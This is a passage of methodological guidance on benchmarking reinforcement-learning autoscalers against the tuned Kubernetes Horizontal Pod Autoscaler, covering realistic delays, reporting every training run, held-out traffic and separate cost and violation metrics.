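Researchers should compare a learned controller with a rule that operators use, and tune both equally carefully. *Autoscaler Evaluation and Configuration* (Straesser, Eismann and colleagues, 2023) describes seven patterns of behaviour that indicate a badly configured autoscaler, and checking for these would catch many weak comparisons. Researchers can then run the Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA) at several utilisation targets and plot its service-level violations against its cost. A learned controller is better only if it has fewer violations than an HPA that costs the same.

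Tests should run both controllers under realistic delays of several lengths, including start-up delays. The ten-second lag in Khilji and colleagues' main test is short compared with the two-minute total delay in the earlier example service. Some tests should run on real machines, where replicas compete for hardware and health checks restart them.

Researchers should train each learning algorithm several times and report every run as well as the average, because an operator installs only one trained policy. If three of five runs collapse to a single replica, as TD3's apparently did, a good average from the other two doesn't help an operator who installs a policy from one of the three. The tests should also include traffic and software versions that were not used to train or tune either controller.

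Khilji and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their rules and disturbances before testing, so that they can't pick convenient ones afterwards. They also recommend that researchers publish enough material for others to repeat the work and treat negative results as evidence. They want journals and conferences to reward such evidence, because researchers currently gain more from beating an easy benchmark.

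Finally, the results should list violations, cost and scaling changes separately so that each company can work out which controller suits it. A payment company might pay for ten extra replicas to prevent one slow minute, while a company that processes data overnight might not pay for any. *BatchBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for large data-processing jobs, would record cost, missed deadlines, response speed and the frequency of scaling actions separately.
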